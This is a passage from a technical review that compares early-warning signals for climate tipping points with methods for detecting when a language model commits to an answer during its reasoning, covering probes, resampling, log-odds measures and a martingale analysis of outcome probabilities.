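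An error of less than a tenth in the estimated recovery rate can move the projected date by half a century or more. Suppose the recovery rate, k, was 1 a century ago and is 0.77 now. Then k² has fallen from 1 to 0.6, and at that pace it would reach zero in another 150 years. If the present rate is really 0.71, about 100 years remain, and if it is 0.84, about 240 years remain.

Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components from historical data*, argue that such dates are unreliable even if a tipping point is approaching. They object that the straight line assumes both a fold and a steady push toward it, and that sea surface temperature in one region may not represent the circulation. They add that ships took few measurements in the nineteenth century, and that the methods used to fill the gaps can change the variance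 and autocorrelation of the record. When Ben-Yami and colleagues allowed for such uncertainties, the predicted dates ranged from 2050 to 8065.

The circulation may still be losing stability even if nobody can predict when it would collapse, and detecting that loss requires fewer assumptions than predicting the date. But the objection about the data also applies to detection, because a change in how people measured the ocean can be mistaken for a change in the ocean itself.

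*Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues, 2025) examined the straight-line method in simulations. The method could predict well when conditions moved steadily through a fold. It could fail if conditions reversed direction, if the system was still too far from the fold for the simple equation to hold, or if a different part of the system began to control the recovery rate. A good fit to the past trend could not rule out any of these problems.

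They also studied cascades, in which one system tips and pushes a faster one toward its own threshold. Suppose outside conditions change over 1,000 years, the slow system takes 50 years to tip, and the fast system tips during those 50 years. The fast system is under little pressure and shows no loss of stability until the slow one starts to tip, so it can give at most a few decades of warning. Monitoring only the fast system would miss centuries of possible warning from the slow one.

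### What recent methods add

Machine learning can find patterns that variance and autocorrelation miss. But the neural network from the previous section missed the flickering in real records, and a different learned model failed on O'Brien and colleagues' lake data. Both results suggest that a detector trained on simulations can fail on real systems that are unlike the simulations.

Another approach is to use several indicators, because each measures something different. *Beyond Critical Slowing Down* (Chekroun and Lucarini, 2026) applied three to a climate model that tracks temperature by latitude and can tip from a warm state into a frozen one.

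- Recovery rates show which part of the system is slowing down. Near the threshold several of them fell together, but a given measurement reflected this only if it responded to the parts that were slowing.
- Extreme values show whether the system is making longer excursions toward the other state. As the threshold approached, extremely cold years became more clustered and their lower limit less sharp, and the change was much weaker for extremely warm years. Variance would hide this difference because it treats both directions alike.
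- The pattern across latitudes shows whether the system still moves in a coordinated way. Near the threshold, the same number of basic patterns reproduced the temperature field less accurately.

On this view, one aspect of a system can change before another, so the low agreement Gsell's team found among indicators does not necessarily mean that some of them were wrong. But this view also makes the warnings harder to test. If a signal from any one of several indicators counts as a success, each added indicator raises the chance of a false alarm, so researchers need to choose the indicators and their thresholds before looking at the outcome. Chekroun and Lucarini worked with a single model approaching a known bifurcation and did not measure false alarms. They also found that a small change in how the model represents reflected sunlight could create two additional folds, so the number of tipping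 points depended on a detail that observations may not determine.

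## When does a language model commit to an answer, and how can that be measured?

In the lake experiments, chlorophyll readings showed when the algae had taken over, but there is no comparable gauge for reasoning text. The answer appears at the end, though the model may have been almost certain to reach it since the first line. Researchers have proposed several ways to locate the point of commitment, and their results for a single trace can differ by almost the whole length of the reasoning. Much of this disagreement comes from the methods measuring different things rather than from error.

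### Resampling from every token

The most direct method is Forking Paths Analysis, which Bigelow and colleagues developed to estimate the outcome distribution at every token of a response.

1. The model answers the question once, always taking its top token. This response is the base path.
2. At each position, the researchers list the tokens that the model could plausibly have written there, up to ten, each with a probability of at least 5%.
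3. For each of these tokens, the model writes 30 completions, and a second model extracts the final answer from each one.
4. The researchers combine the answers, weighting them by the model's own probabilities. This gives the outcome distribution at that position.

Step 3 accounts for nearly all the computation. Suppose a response has 150 tokens, with three plausible tokens at each position and 30 completions for each of those, averaging 75 tokens. The total is 150 × 3 × 30 × 75, or about a million generated tokens. Bigelow and colleagues give the same figure for a typical response, which cost them about two dollars with GPT-3.5. A longer response has more positions and longer completions, so the number of generated tokens grows with the square of the length. A trace of 1,500 tokens would take about 100 million.

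To find abrupt changes, they reduced each distribution to a single number, its distance from the distribution at the first token. They then fitted straight segments to these distances, allowing jumps between segments, and counted a change point when the odds in favour of at least one jump exceeded nine to one. This works only on a finished response because the fit uses tokens both before and after a jump.

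The share of responses with a change point varied by task, from 63% in a puzzle about joining the last letters of four names to zero in a coin-flipping puzzle. It was 43% for general exam questions, around 30% for mathematics and multi-step trivia, and 7% for short stories. In most of the responses without a change point, the model was confident in one answer from start to finish. On most of these tasks, therefore, only a minority of responses show an undecided model suddenly tipping, and the rest have no tipping point for a warning signal to predict.

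Some of the forking tokens looked trivial. In one grade-school problem, the likely answer depended on whether the model opened a parenthesis to add a detail the solution did not need.

### Scoring the possible answers

Stopping a trace at some token and having the model finish it once by greedy decoding can't show whether the model had already committed to an answer if the trace itself came from greedy decoding. Greedy decoding always picks the same next token after the same text, so restarting at token 20 reproduces token 21, then token 22, and so on to the same answer. Every trace would look committed from its first token, even one in which the model was almost evenly split.

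Zhang and colleagues avoid this by reading the model's probabilities directly. For a yes-or-no question, they compute

δ = ln P(yes) − ln P(no)

where P(yes) is the probability that the model would continue the current text with a set phrase such as "Verdict: yes". At δ = 2, "yes" is about 7.4 times as likely as "no", which gives it 88% of the probability that the two share. They date commitment to the first token at which the eventual answer leads by at least 2 and then stays ahead until the verdict appears. The lead is the number of tokens from there to the verdict.

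They tested this on 352 questions with Qwen3-4B. Most asked whether the sum of four numbers was even, and the model had to fill in a template of five short lines. Responses were roughly 35 to 55 tokens long. The mean lead was 17 to 20 tokens on the even-or-odd questions, though the median was only about 10, and the mean was 31 on a set that compared two sums. When they repeated the test with stricter control of the output format, the mean lead fell to about 4 tokens on the even-or-odd questions and 14 on the comparisons.

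A lead of 4 tokens is weak evidence of a hidden decision. The fourth line of the basic template already contains "even" or "odd", so a human reader could use that word to predict the verdict a few tokens before it appeared. The longer leads are harder to explain this way.

The measure tracks the model's eventual answer, whether or not that answer is correct. On eight of the ten comparison questions that the model got wrong, it had committed to the wrong verdict an average of 19 tokens before stating it.

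δ is hard to use live because the leading answer may still change. On the even-or-odd questions, it changed two to seven times per trace on average. Zhang and colleagues tried a simple live rule that treated the model as committed once δ had reached 2 in either direction and the same answer had led for three tokens. On those questions, the rule identified the eventual answer 51% to 52% of the time, no better than chance. Rules they tuned on other traces were 90% to 100% correct and gave 6 to 18 tokens of warning. But each tuned rule also required a minimum share of the response to be complete, ranging from 35% to 75%. That requirement is easy to apply only when every response follows the same template.

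Their steering changed no final answers. At its strongest, it shifted δ by an average of 0.115, while the typical margin between the answers was about 2.6, so the result leaves open whether stronger steering could change an answer.

### On course for an answer that the model has not worked out

δ shows which verdict the model would favour if it had to state one immediately, while the outcome distribution shows which verdict it will reach after writing the rest of its reasoning. These can be very different. Qwen3-4B answered all 288 even-or-odd questions correctly, so completions sampled from the first token would probably have ended in the right answer nearly every time. The model was therefore probably committed before it had added any numbers if commitment is measured by the outcome distribution, but not until a few tokens before the end if it is measured by δ.

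Both dates are valid, because a model's eventual answer can be reliably settled before the model is able to give it. Similarly, someone who types a sum into a calculator has fixed the result before the machine computes it.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) uses a guessing game to warn against a related mistake, which is to assume that a model had chosen its answer before it was asked. A user tells a model to choose a secret number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". Several turns later, the user asks for the number and the model answers 7. If someone repeats the game with exactly the same text up to that question, the model is in exactly the same state each time, but it may still give different numbers. In that case, the model chose the number only when it sampled its reply. Asking for an answer early therefore shows what the model would answer at that point,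 but doesn't prove that it had already chosen.

### Reading the answer from the activations

Researchers can use a probe to look for the answer without adding any text. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked for it before the reasoning began. They recorded the activations of five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters at the last token of the prompt, which ended in "Let's think step by step:". Their probe was the difference between the average activations for questions the model went on to answer "yes" and those it answered "no". They scored each new question by how closely its activations aligned with that difference.

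They measured success by the AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen "yes" question higher than a randomly chosen "no" question. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. For questions that the model had answered correctly, they also replaced its reasoning with either an ellipsis or reasoning that pointed to the wrong answer.

| Task | AUROC before any reasoning | Answer changed when reasoning was removed | Answer changed when reasoning was wrong |
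|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Judging whether an action is acceptable | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Judging whether a sports sentence is plausible | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Working out the order of three objects | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The ranges cover the five models. On anachronisms, the probe predicted the eventual answer almost perfectly before the model wrote anything, yet wrong reasoning changed that answer more than half the time. A model can therefore favor an answer strongly from the start and still be moved to a different one.

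On the ordering task, the probe performed poorly, but the models gave the same answer in at least 80% of cases when Cox and colleagues removed the reasoning. Poor probe performance therefore does not prove that a model is undecided. The models may have computed the answer only when they had to state it, which a probe at the end of the prompt would miss.

A strong probe can also mislead. On an easy question, it may detect only which answer is correct, and so predict the model's answer because the model gets the question right. To test whether the probe's direction influenced the answer, Cox and colleagues added it to the activations at every generated token. This flipped more answers than adding a random direction of the same size. Random directions still flipped up to about half of the answers, as expected if they damaged the model and left it guessing between two options. Because the steering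 continued through the tokens that stated the answer, some of its effect may have come from changing those words directly. But the reasoning sometimes changed too. One steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, then drew the conclusion that followed.

The results were much weaker in GPT-OSS 20B, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length. The probe scored above 0.9 only on anachronisms, where it could detect the answer early. Steering had almost no effect on any task, including anachronisms.

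*Hidden Commitment* describes a different setting in which steering worked better. When two supplied documents contradicted each other, one direction in a very small Qwen model tracked which document the answer would follow, and steering along it changed the choice.

### Following the answer through long reasoning

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma et al., 2026) followed two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, through their whole chains of thought and compared three ways of predicting their final answers to multiple-choice questions.

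- A probe read the activations. Probes that looked at a single token performed near chance, so the researchers used one that learned which of the tokens so far to give weight to.
- Forced answering cut the reasoning short and prompted the model to choose immediately.
- Another language model read the reasoning so far and predicted the final choice, or replied that the text did not yet reveal one.

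On MMLU, a broad exam that mostly tests recall, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the start, while the reader of the text lagged well behind. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces, the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% throughout. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together, most clearly for DeepSeek-R1. How difficult the questions are for the particular model also seems to matter, since the answer to MMLU questions became readable later in smaller models of the DeepSeek family.

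Once trained, such a probe takes little extra compute to run while the model reasons, because it uses activations the model already computes. It requires access to those activations and, in this form, a fixed set of answer options. Boppana and colleagues used it to end the reasoning early. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 when the probe reached 95% confidence cut token use by 68% on MMLU and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA, a threshold of 80% halved token use and also kept 97% of the original accuracy.

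High confidence at one moment doesn't establish commitment, because the model may still change its answer. On a question about what a line of code would print in Python 3, the probe reached 90% confidence in the answer that would be right for Python 2. At step 38, the model considered the differences between the versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer. A system that stopped the reasoning at 90% confidence would have kept the wrong answer. Averages over hundreds of questions can hide such cases, where a well-timed intervention would matter most.

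The probe can also help check whether a model that writes "wait" is really reconsidering. Steps that backtracked, reconsidered or announced a sudden realisation made up 2.0% of steps in traces with high confidence throughout, against 4.5% in other traces. Such text is therefore some evidence that the answer is still open. It did not reliably show exactly when the answer changed, because whether the text or the probe shifted first varied by model and dataset.

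### Changing a step and watching the answer

Probes show what someone can predict from the model's state, but researchers have to change parts of the reasoning to find out which ones influence the answer.

One way is to resample whole sentences. The model rewrites the trace from a given sentence onward many times, and the researchers keep the versions in which the new sentence means something different. They then compare the answers with those that follow the original sentence. *Thought Branches* (2025) measures the gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

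importance = Σ p(answer) × ln[p(answer) / q(answer)]

where p is the distribution of answers after a different sentence and q is the distribution after the original one. The result is zero if the sentence makes no difference.

In the lamp problem from the first section, suppose each clause counts as a sentence. The probability of the right answer is 0.07 after "so we add 20% of 60" and 0.93 after the alternative, dividing by 0.8. The importance of "so we add 20% of 60" is 0.93 × ln(0.93/0.07) + 0.07 × ln(0.07/0.93), or about 2.2. The arithmetic that follows only lowers the probability from 0.07 to 0.02, so its importance is about 0.04.

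*Thought Anchors* (2025) reports that in reasoning traces from two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, sentences that set out a plan or dealt with uncertainty influenced the answer more than sentences that did calculations or recalled facts. A trace has far fewer sentences than tokens, so measuring influence sentence by sentence takes much less compute than Forking Paths Analysis, but it cannot locate a fork within a sentence.

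Resampling can underestimate a sentence's effect because models often write the same idea again later. *Thought Branches* therefore also measures the effect of keeping the idea out of the entire trace, which can take several rounds of replacement.

The alternative is to insert an error. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) corrupted one step, deleted everything after it, and measured the margin between the model's scores for the right answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer. They expressed the loss as a percentage of the original margin, so a fall from 4 to 1 is a loss of 75% and a rise from 4 to 6 is a loss of −50%.

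They tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on bracket matching, logic and grade-school mathematics. The step that did the most damage when corrupted typically came 70% to 85% of the way through the chain, a point they call the reasoning horizon. Steps after it had little effect or a negative one. On the mathematics problems, corruption cut the margins of two models by more than 96% on average. On the logic problems, the third model, Gemma 2 9B, gave the right answer 99% of the time, but its margin grew by about half when they corrupted its reasoning, so it evidently did not need that reasoning to answer.

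The horizon is a rough guide to commitment at best. Ye and colleagues define it as the step where corruption does the most damage, so corrupting later steps does less damage by definition. On the mathematics problems, it fell at step five of six, which left only one later step to compare. It is also an average over many problems, all of which the model had answered correctly. Because the researchers deleted everything after the error, the models had no chance to correct it.

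Inserting errors and resampling can also give legitimately different results. If someone changed the 12 in the lamp trace to 14, the model would probably answer 74, so the answer depends heavily on the arithmetic. Resampling shows little influence there because the outcome was practically settled at "add", and without the change the model would almost always have written 12.

### Looking for commitment across many traces

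Two further methods find patterns over many questions or runs, and neither gives a date for a single trace.

In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to predict whether a model's final answer would be wrong, using only the model's next-token probabilities, which some commercial providers disclose. They gave the classifier measures of uncertainty, such as mean and maximum entropy, computed over the first 128 tokens of each trace, then repeated this with windows of up to 2,048 tokens and with the full trace. Their score for the classifier combined the share of its alarms that were right with the share of failures it caught.

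They expected two patterns. In committed failure, the model settles on a wrong path early and the later tokens only add noise, so the score rises to a peak, which they call the commitment point, and then falls. In persistent uncertainty, the model never settles, so the score keeps rising until the end of the trace. They classed 14 of the 23 combinations of model and dataset as committed and 9 as persistent, and they report that the predictions held in 20 of the 23.

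That count is weak evidence because all 14 combinations were bound to succeed. The study classed a combination as committed if an early window had beaten the full trace, then counted the same fact as a successful prediction. Picking the best of up to six windows also favours the early ones, just as accepting a signal from any of six indicators made warnings easy to find in the lakes. In the committed group, the best early window beat the full trace by an average of only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1.

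The peak also may not reflect commitment. The start of a trace may show that a question is hard for the model, which would predict failure even if the model had not yet committed to an answer.

The distinction between the two patterns could still be useful. A common way to check an answer is to sample several and see whether they agree, but this check fails if the model makes the same mistake every time. Thoria and colleagues tested three models on GPQA, and in all three, agreement and the uncertainty measures together predicted failure better than agreement alone. The gains were 0.026 to 0.045, too small to distinguish from chance in any one model.

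In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) instead compared repeated runs of an agent that searches documents to answer trivia questions. They ran Llama 3.1 70B ten times on each of 100 questions and recorded its activations at the end of the fourth step. Runs of the same question tended to vary less in length when their activations were more similar (correlation −0.35). A classifier given only three partial runs per question could tell stable questions from variable ones with an AUROC of 0.81.

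That figure comes from an easy version of the task, which used only the most stable fifth and the most variable fifth of the questions. When Mehta and Datta split all the questions in half, the same kind of classifier reached only 0.73, even with all ten runs.

Much of the similarity arose because some runs had found the same documents. The overlap in retrieved text predicted stability better than the activations did, with a correlation of −0.63, and once the researchers controlled for this overlap, the activations added no detectable predictive power. The relationship between activations and stability also disappeared on hard questions. Runs that agreed on a wrong answer had activations about as similar as runs that were usually right.

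Mehta and Datta also tried to produce commitment by telling the agent after the third step to settle on a strategy. The number of steps varied 28% less than when they added irrelevant text of the same length. The reduction was smaller compared with the unmodified agent, at 15%, and not statistically significant, partly because the irrelevant text had made the runs more variable. Accuracy was 91% with the instruction, 90% with the irrelevant text and 92% with neither. The instruction may have made the agent more consistent, but there is no sign that it improved accuracy.

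### One trace, several dates

The lamp trace shows how much the methods' results can differ. It reads "The sale price is 60 after 20% off, so we add 20% of 60, which is 12, and get 72." The last column of the table gives each method's likely result on this trace.

| Method | Can it run live? | Does it test causes? | Commitment in the lamp trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling every token | No, change points need the finished trace | Yes, by trying other tokens | At "add" |
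| Log-odds between answers | Only with a tuned rule | No | Between "add" and "12", once 72 leads for good |
| Probe before the reasoning | Yes | Only if combined with steering | None yet, since the two answers are almost level |
| Probe during the reasoning | Yes | No | Wherever its confidence crosses the threshold |
| Resampling sentences | No | Yes | At the clause that contains "add" |
| Corrupting a step | No | Yes | At or after "12", since changing it would change the answer |
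| Uncertainty in early windows | Yes, after training on many traces | No | No date for a single trace |
| Similarity across runs | Yes, with several runs at once | No | No date for a single trace |

The methods that test causes are slow and need a finished trace. The methods that can run while the model is generating only measure how predictable the answer is, and in the Python example the prediction was wrong despite high confidence. Intervening before the model commits requires one of these live methods, but the only way to check whether it works is to resample from the same tokens afterwards.

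The method used to date commitment also affects how early a warning appears. Suppose a detector goes off at the word "of" in "add 20% of 60". The warning is too late if the model committed at "add", but several tokens early if it committed at the later "12". A study can therefore report a useful lead time only because it dates commitment late.

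## Should critical slowing down be expected in text generation at all?

Critical slowing down should not be expected in text generation by default. The theory assumes a stable state, a condition that slowly weakens that state, weak noise and a long record, and ordinary text generation does not clearly provide any of these. The probability of a given final answer also follows a rule that gives it no recovery rate, so there is no recovery to slow down. Other quantities, such as a model's activations, don't follow that rule and could in principle slow down, but they would be autocorrelated even if they didn't, because text itself is autocorrelated.

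### Checking the assumptions

In the lake experiments, the researchers added fertiliser or predators slowly compared with how fast the plankton responded. While a model generates text, its weights, prompt and sampling temperature stay fixed, and only the text changes. Each new token acts as a random disturbance, updates the state and permanently changes the conditions for all later tokens. In the lamp problem, the word "add" changes those conditions in a single step.

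Physicists have reported critical slowing down in generated text, but they found it by comparing runs at different temperatures. In *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages*, Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima (2024) generated many texts at each temperature with the small model Pythia-160M and replaced every word with its part of speech. They then measured how strongly a proper noun at one position was associated with a proper noun later in the text.

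- At temperature 0.4, the correlation levelled off above zero however far apart the positions were, because the model fell into repetition.
- At 1.6, where the text was incomprehensible, it faded quickly.
- Near 1, it followed a power law, falling in proportion to the distance raised to the power −0.2. The mix of word types also settled slowly, which is the critical slowing down.

Temperature here corresponds to m in the fold equation, but it stays fixed during a run. A model sampling at temperature 1 is therefore as close to this critical point at its first token as at its last, whether or not it is about to settle on an answer. The location of the transition also varies between studies. Mikhaylovskiy (2025), in *States of LLM-generated Texts and Phase Transitions between them*, puts it between 0.7 and 1. Power-law correlations do not prove that a critical point exists, since *Power-Law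 Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages* (2026) reports them in an artificial language with no apparent critical temperature.

A resting state is just as hard to identify. A model stuck repeating one sentence has an obvious one, but a model halfway through a problem should be making progress, and it can only add words, not remove them. If a resting state exists, it must be defined by some summary of the text or activations that returns to its earlier value after a small perturbation.

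Johnson, Huo and Li (2026), in *Temperature-driven inversion and nonlinear dynamics in ChatGPT-like AIs*, looked for such a summary in Llama-3.1-70B, a large open model from Meta. They found a direction in its activations that separated repetitive runs from varied ones, and tracked the model's position x along it from token to token. They propose that x follows

xₙ₊₁ ≈ a + bxₙ − cxₙ³ + κxₙ₋₁ + noise

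where a is a constant bias, b is the strength of the feedback from the current value, c limits growth and κ is a short memory. With suitable coefficients, this equation has two valleys and can lose one of them in a fold. When they fitted it to data, however, straight-line versions predicted the next x about as well as curved ones. Adding the previous value helped a little, improving predictions by a median of 4.6%. A straight-line equation is enough for recovery, and so for slowing down, but it can't produce a second valley. The coordinate also measures repetition, which is a different matter from which answer a model will reach.

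Sampling noise varies from token to token and can be strong. About half of the tokens that Wang and colleagues measured were almost deterministic, but a single forking token can lower the probability of the right answer from 0.52 to 0.07. Such a shift most resembles noise-induced tipping, which can happen without a prior loss of stability. Greedy decoding has no sampling noise, so any fluctuations come from the content of the text and don't show how generation recovers from noise.

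Small disturbances may not fade smoothly either. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) made tiny random changes to the numerical form of a prompt and found that neighbouring runs moved apart in intermittent jumps, though the distance between them stayed bounded. We would expect this if a small disturbance had little effect until it changed a token.

Finally, the records are short. The responses in Zhang and colleagues' test of commitment were roughly 35 to 55 tokens long, about the minimum for one window. Long reasoning traces have thousands of tokens, but much of their token-to-token variation is spelling and grammar. With one measurement per sentence, a 200-sentence trace gives only four separate windows of 50. Traces also move from restating the problem to planning, calculating and checking. Each phase has its own vocabulary, so the statistics can change even when the model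 is not about to change its answer.

### Why the outcome probability has no recovery rate

Let pₜ be the probability of some outcome, such as ending in the right answer, given the first t tokens and the model's own sampling from there on. Every way of reaching the outcome passes through some next token. If the model samples token j with probability qⱼ, and the outcome then has probability pₜ₊₁(j), it follows that

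pₜ = Σⱼ qⱼ pₜ₊₁(j)

The 0.52 in the lamp problem came from this sum. The average of the possible next values always equals the present value. A series with this property is called a martingale, and the standard example is a gambler's money in a fair game. *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Liu and Zhu, 2026) uses the same argument to calculate how much accuracy is lost by judging an answer's reliability before the model has finished it.

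It follows that the steps of pₜ are uncorrelated, because the next step averages zero whatever has happened so far. A state displaced from the bottom of a valley, however, tends to move back toward it. In the terms used for lakes, the recovery rate of pₜ is zero from the first token, so it cannot decline toward zero as commitment approaches.

The levels of pₜ, unlike the steps, are highly autocorrelated, because each value is the previous one plus a step, and they look like a random walk. For a random walk with steady steps, the lag-1 autocorrelation measured in a window of n points is roughly 1 − 5/n, which is 0.90 for 50 points and 0.99 for 500. In the fold model, a value of 0.90 meant that the system was close to tipping, but here it reflects only the length of the window.

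The martingale property also fixes how much pₜ moves in total. The change from start to finish is the sum of all the steps. When that sum is squared, the products of different steps average zero, which leaves only the squared steps:

expected sum of squared steps = expected value of (p_T − p₀)²

If the answer is known at the end, p_T is 1 with probability p₀ and 0 otherwise. The right-hand side is then p₀(1 − p₀)² + (1 − p₀)p₀², which simplifies to p₀(1 − p₀).

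Suppose p₀ is 0.5, so the total is 0.25. A single fork that moves the probability straight to 0 or 1 accounts for all of it, since 0.5² = 0.25. If the probability instead moves up or down by 0.05 at a time, it takes 100 steps on average to reach 0 or 1, and 100 × 0.05² is also 0.25. pₜ shows no sign of the single fork before it happens. With small steps, a value such as 0.9 shows that the outcome is close to settled, but the trend can't be extrapolated, because at 0.7 the probability is as likely to fall to 0.65 as to rise to 0.75.

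Flickering in pₜ is limited too. From a probability of 0.1, the chance of ever reaching 0.9 is at most 0.1/0.9, or one in nine, because a higher chance would make the average future value exceed 0.1. The same limit applies to falling from 0.9 to 0.1, so at most one run in 81 can make that fall and then return to 0.9. If a model kept switching between two answers, some completions from any point would end in each answer, and pₜ would stay in the middle. The switching could show only in another quantity, such as the answer the model would give if it had to stop immediately. That answer changed several times per trace on Zhang and colleagues' even-or-odd questions.

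### How a false trend can appear

The martingale property holds only if the completions use the same model and sampling settings as the trace itself. In Forking Paths Analysis, the base path always takes the top token while the completions are sampled, so the outcome probability along that path can drift.

The researchers also must not select traces by how they ended. Among runs of the lamp problem that end in 75, about 94% chose "divide" at the fork. In those runs, the average probability of ending in 75 rises from 0.52 to 0.87 just after the fork, although no observer could have predicted a rise at the time. Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove more generally, in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, that among traces that turn out to be correct, the probability of success never falls on average from one token to the next. The bias is reversed in traces that turn out wrong, so a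 study that collects failed traces and looks back from the failure would find a decline leading up to it. Old lake records can similarly seem to contain warnings when they are chosen because the lakes collapsed.

Individual traces are far less orderly than the average. Bachmann and colleagues sampled 128 responses to each of 30 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and analysed the correct responses to problems that the model sometimes got wrong. Across six models, only 15% to 45% of these traces had a steadily rising probability of success. Sharp jumps occurred in 36% to 62% and sharp drops in 5% to 41%. Some jumps came at a recognisable insight and others at steps that looked trivial.

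An analyst could also mistake estimation error for a pull back toward a resting state. Even with the 128 completions per position that Bachmann and colleagues used, an estimate near 0.5 has a standard error of 0.044, almost as large as the 0.05 steps in the example above. An estimate that is too high produces a false rise followed by a false fall, so the measured correlation between neighbouring steps would be about −0.3 instead of zero.

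None of this applies to the beliefs a model states, because nothing forces changes in those beliefs to average to zero. *Martingale Score* (2025) tests whether the change in a model's stated belief during reasoning can be predicted from its initial belief, and treats a positive relationship as a sign of entrenchment. In *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), models answered the same question repeatedly with their earlier answers in view, and the average answer drifted before steadying. Critical slowing down is therefore still possible in stated beliefs, in the log-odds between answers and in activations, though the martingale argument gives no reason to expect it there.

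### Measuring an imminent decision

The martingale property fixes the average of the next step but not its size. A model may write fifty tokens that hardly affect the answer and then one that decides it. The quantity that captures this is the variance of the outcome probability over the possible next tokens:

Vₜ = Σⱼ qⱼ (pₜ₊₁(j) − pₜ)²

This one-step decision variance is 0.185 just before the model writes "add" or "divide" in the lamp problem. The total variance expected from that point to the end is 0.52 × 0.48, or about 0.25, so that one token accounts for about three-quarters of it.

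Next-token entropy takes much less computation, but it is only a rough proxy. Three moments in the lamp problem show how far the two can differ. The first and last use invented probabilities for the next word.

| Possible next tokens | Probability of 75 after each | Entropy | Decision variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "so" (0.50) or "thus" (0.50) | 0.52 or 0.52 | 0.69 | 0 |
| "add" (0.48) or "divide" (0.52) | 0.07 or 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.185 |
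| "and" (0.98) or "wait" (0.02), after "which is 12" | 0.02 or 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.012 |

Choosing between synonyms raises the entropy but doesn't affect the answer. The choice between "and" and "wait" has a seventh of that entropy, yet it does affect the answer because "wait", though rare, would probably lead the model to correct itself. Zhu and colleagues note that free-text answers contain redundant tokens, as the synonyms are here, and that some uncertainty measures therefore give more weight to tokens that contribute to the final answer.

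Entropy can still show that a token is not a major fork. Pinsker's inequality implies that the decision variance is at most half the entropy. Half of the tokens have an entropy below 0.01, so their decision variance is below 0.005. None of these tokens is a major fork, although many of them together could add up to a gradual commitment.

The decision variance is a poor live monitor because it requires completions from every plausible next token and gives only one token of warning. A longer warning would require the text before a fork to differ recognisably from other text, for example if a model usually wrote "so we" before choosing a method. A probe might learn such cues, but they would be features of how the model writes, and there is no reason to expect them to appear as rising autocorrelation.

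### Models in which something does build up

A series of papers by the physicists Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo gives the most explicit account of how a model's output could tip partway through a response. *Multispin Physics of AI Tipping Points and Hallucinations* (Johnson and Huo, 2025) starts with a single attention head, the component that combines information from earlier tokens. The head averages the vectors that represent those tokens, giving more weight to vectors that align with the latest token's. In their simplified version, the next token is the one whose vector aligns best with this average.

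Let A stand for the prompt, B for good content and D for bad content. A dot product such as A·B measures how well two vectors align, taking their lengths into account. Suppose the prompt favours B, and the head has produced n tokens of type B so far. The prompt still contributes e^(A·B)(A·B − A·D) in favour of B. Each B contributes e^(B·B)(B·D − B·B) in favour of D, provided that B·D is larger than B·B. The output switches once the second contribution, added up n times, outweighs the first:

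n* = e^(A·B)(A·B − A·D) / [e^(B·B)(B·D − B·B)], rounded up

In their example, the vectors are A = (0.383, −0.321), B = (0.820, 0) and D = (0.866, 0.500), omitting a third component that is zero. The prompt contributes 0.196 in favour of B, and each B contributes 0.074 in favour of D. Two Bs contribute 0.148, which is less than 0.196, but three contribute 0.222, so the output is BBB followed by D.

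The accumulating text acts here as a gradually changing condition. B's lead over D in the averaged vector shrinks from 0.143 with no Bs to 0.037 with one and 0.009 with two, and with three Bs, D leads by 0.004. Someone who knew the relevant vectors could see the switch coming from the shrinking lead, but not from critical slowing down, because the model has no noise and no valley in which recovery could slow down.

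The switch is also not commitment as defined here. Johnson and Huo describe n* as "hard-wired" from the moment the response begins, because the prompt and the trained vectors determine it. Under greedy decoding, the probability of reaching D is already 1 before the first word, and the three Bs only delay it.

The delayed switch needs B·D to exceed B·B, which is impossible if all the vectors have the same length. Models rescale their activations, which makes the vectors more similar in length. *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) acknowledges that B·B is always larger than B·D after full normalisation, but uses the unnormalised dot products to predict the direction of tipping.

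They tested this on six models with at most a few hundred million parameters. For "Is the Earth flat?" and "Are vaccines dangerous?", the dot products favoured bad content in all six. On the vaccine question, the formula predicted that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, would switch after four good phrases, and its output did start safe and later turn harmful. On the Earth question, the formula predicted a switch after one good phrase, but GPT-2 gave bad content immediately. For a harmless question about the capital of France, the estimated number of good phrases was too uncertain to indicate either outcome.

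Two later papers report larger counts. *Simple picture of how output from ChatGPT-like AI shifts* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) reports that the formula predicted the kind of shift in 94% of unambiguous cases. *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (Huo and Johnson, 2026) extends the theory to many layers and correctly classifies 19 of 21 cases as immediate or delayed, in models of up to 12 billion parameters. Huo and Johnson caution that the two classes were unequal in size, so always guessing the more common one might also have scored well. These results give some support to the idea that competing content can push a small model from one kind of output to another, but they do not show that the output recovers more slowly before the shift.

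### Basins and bifurcations on a different clock

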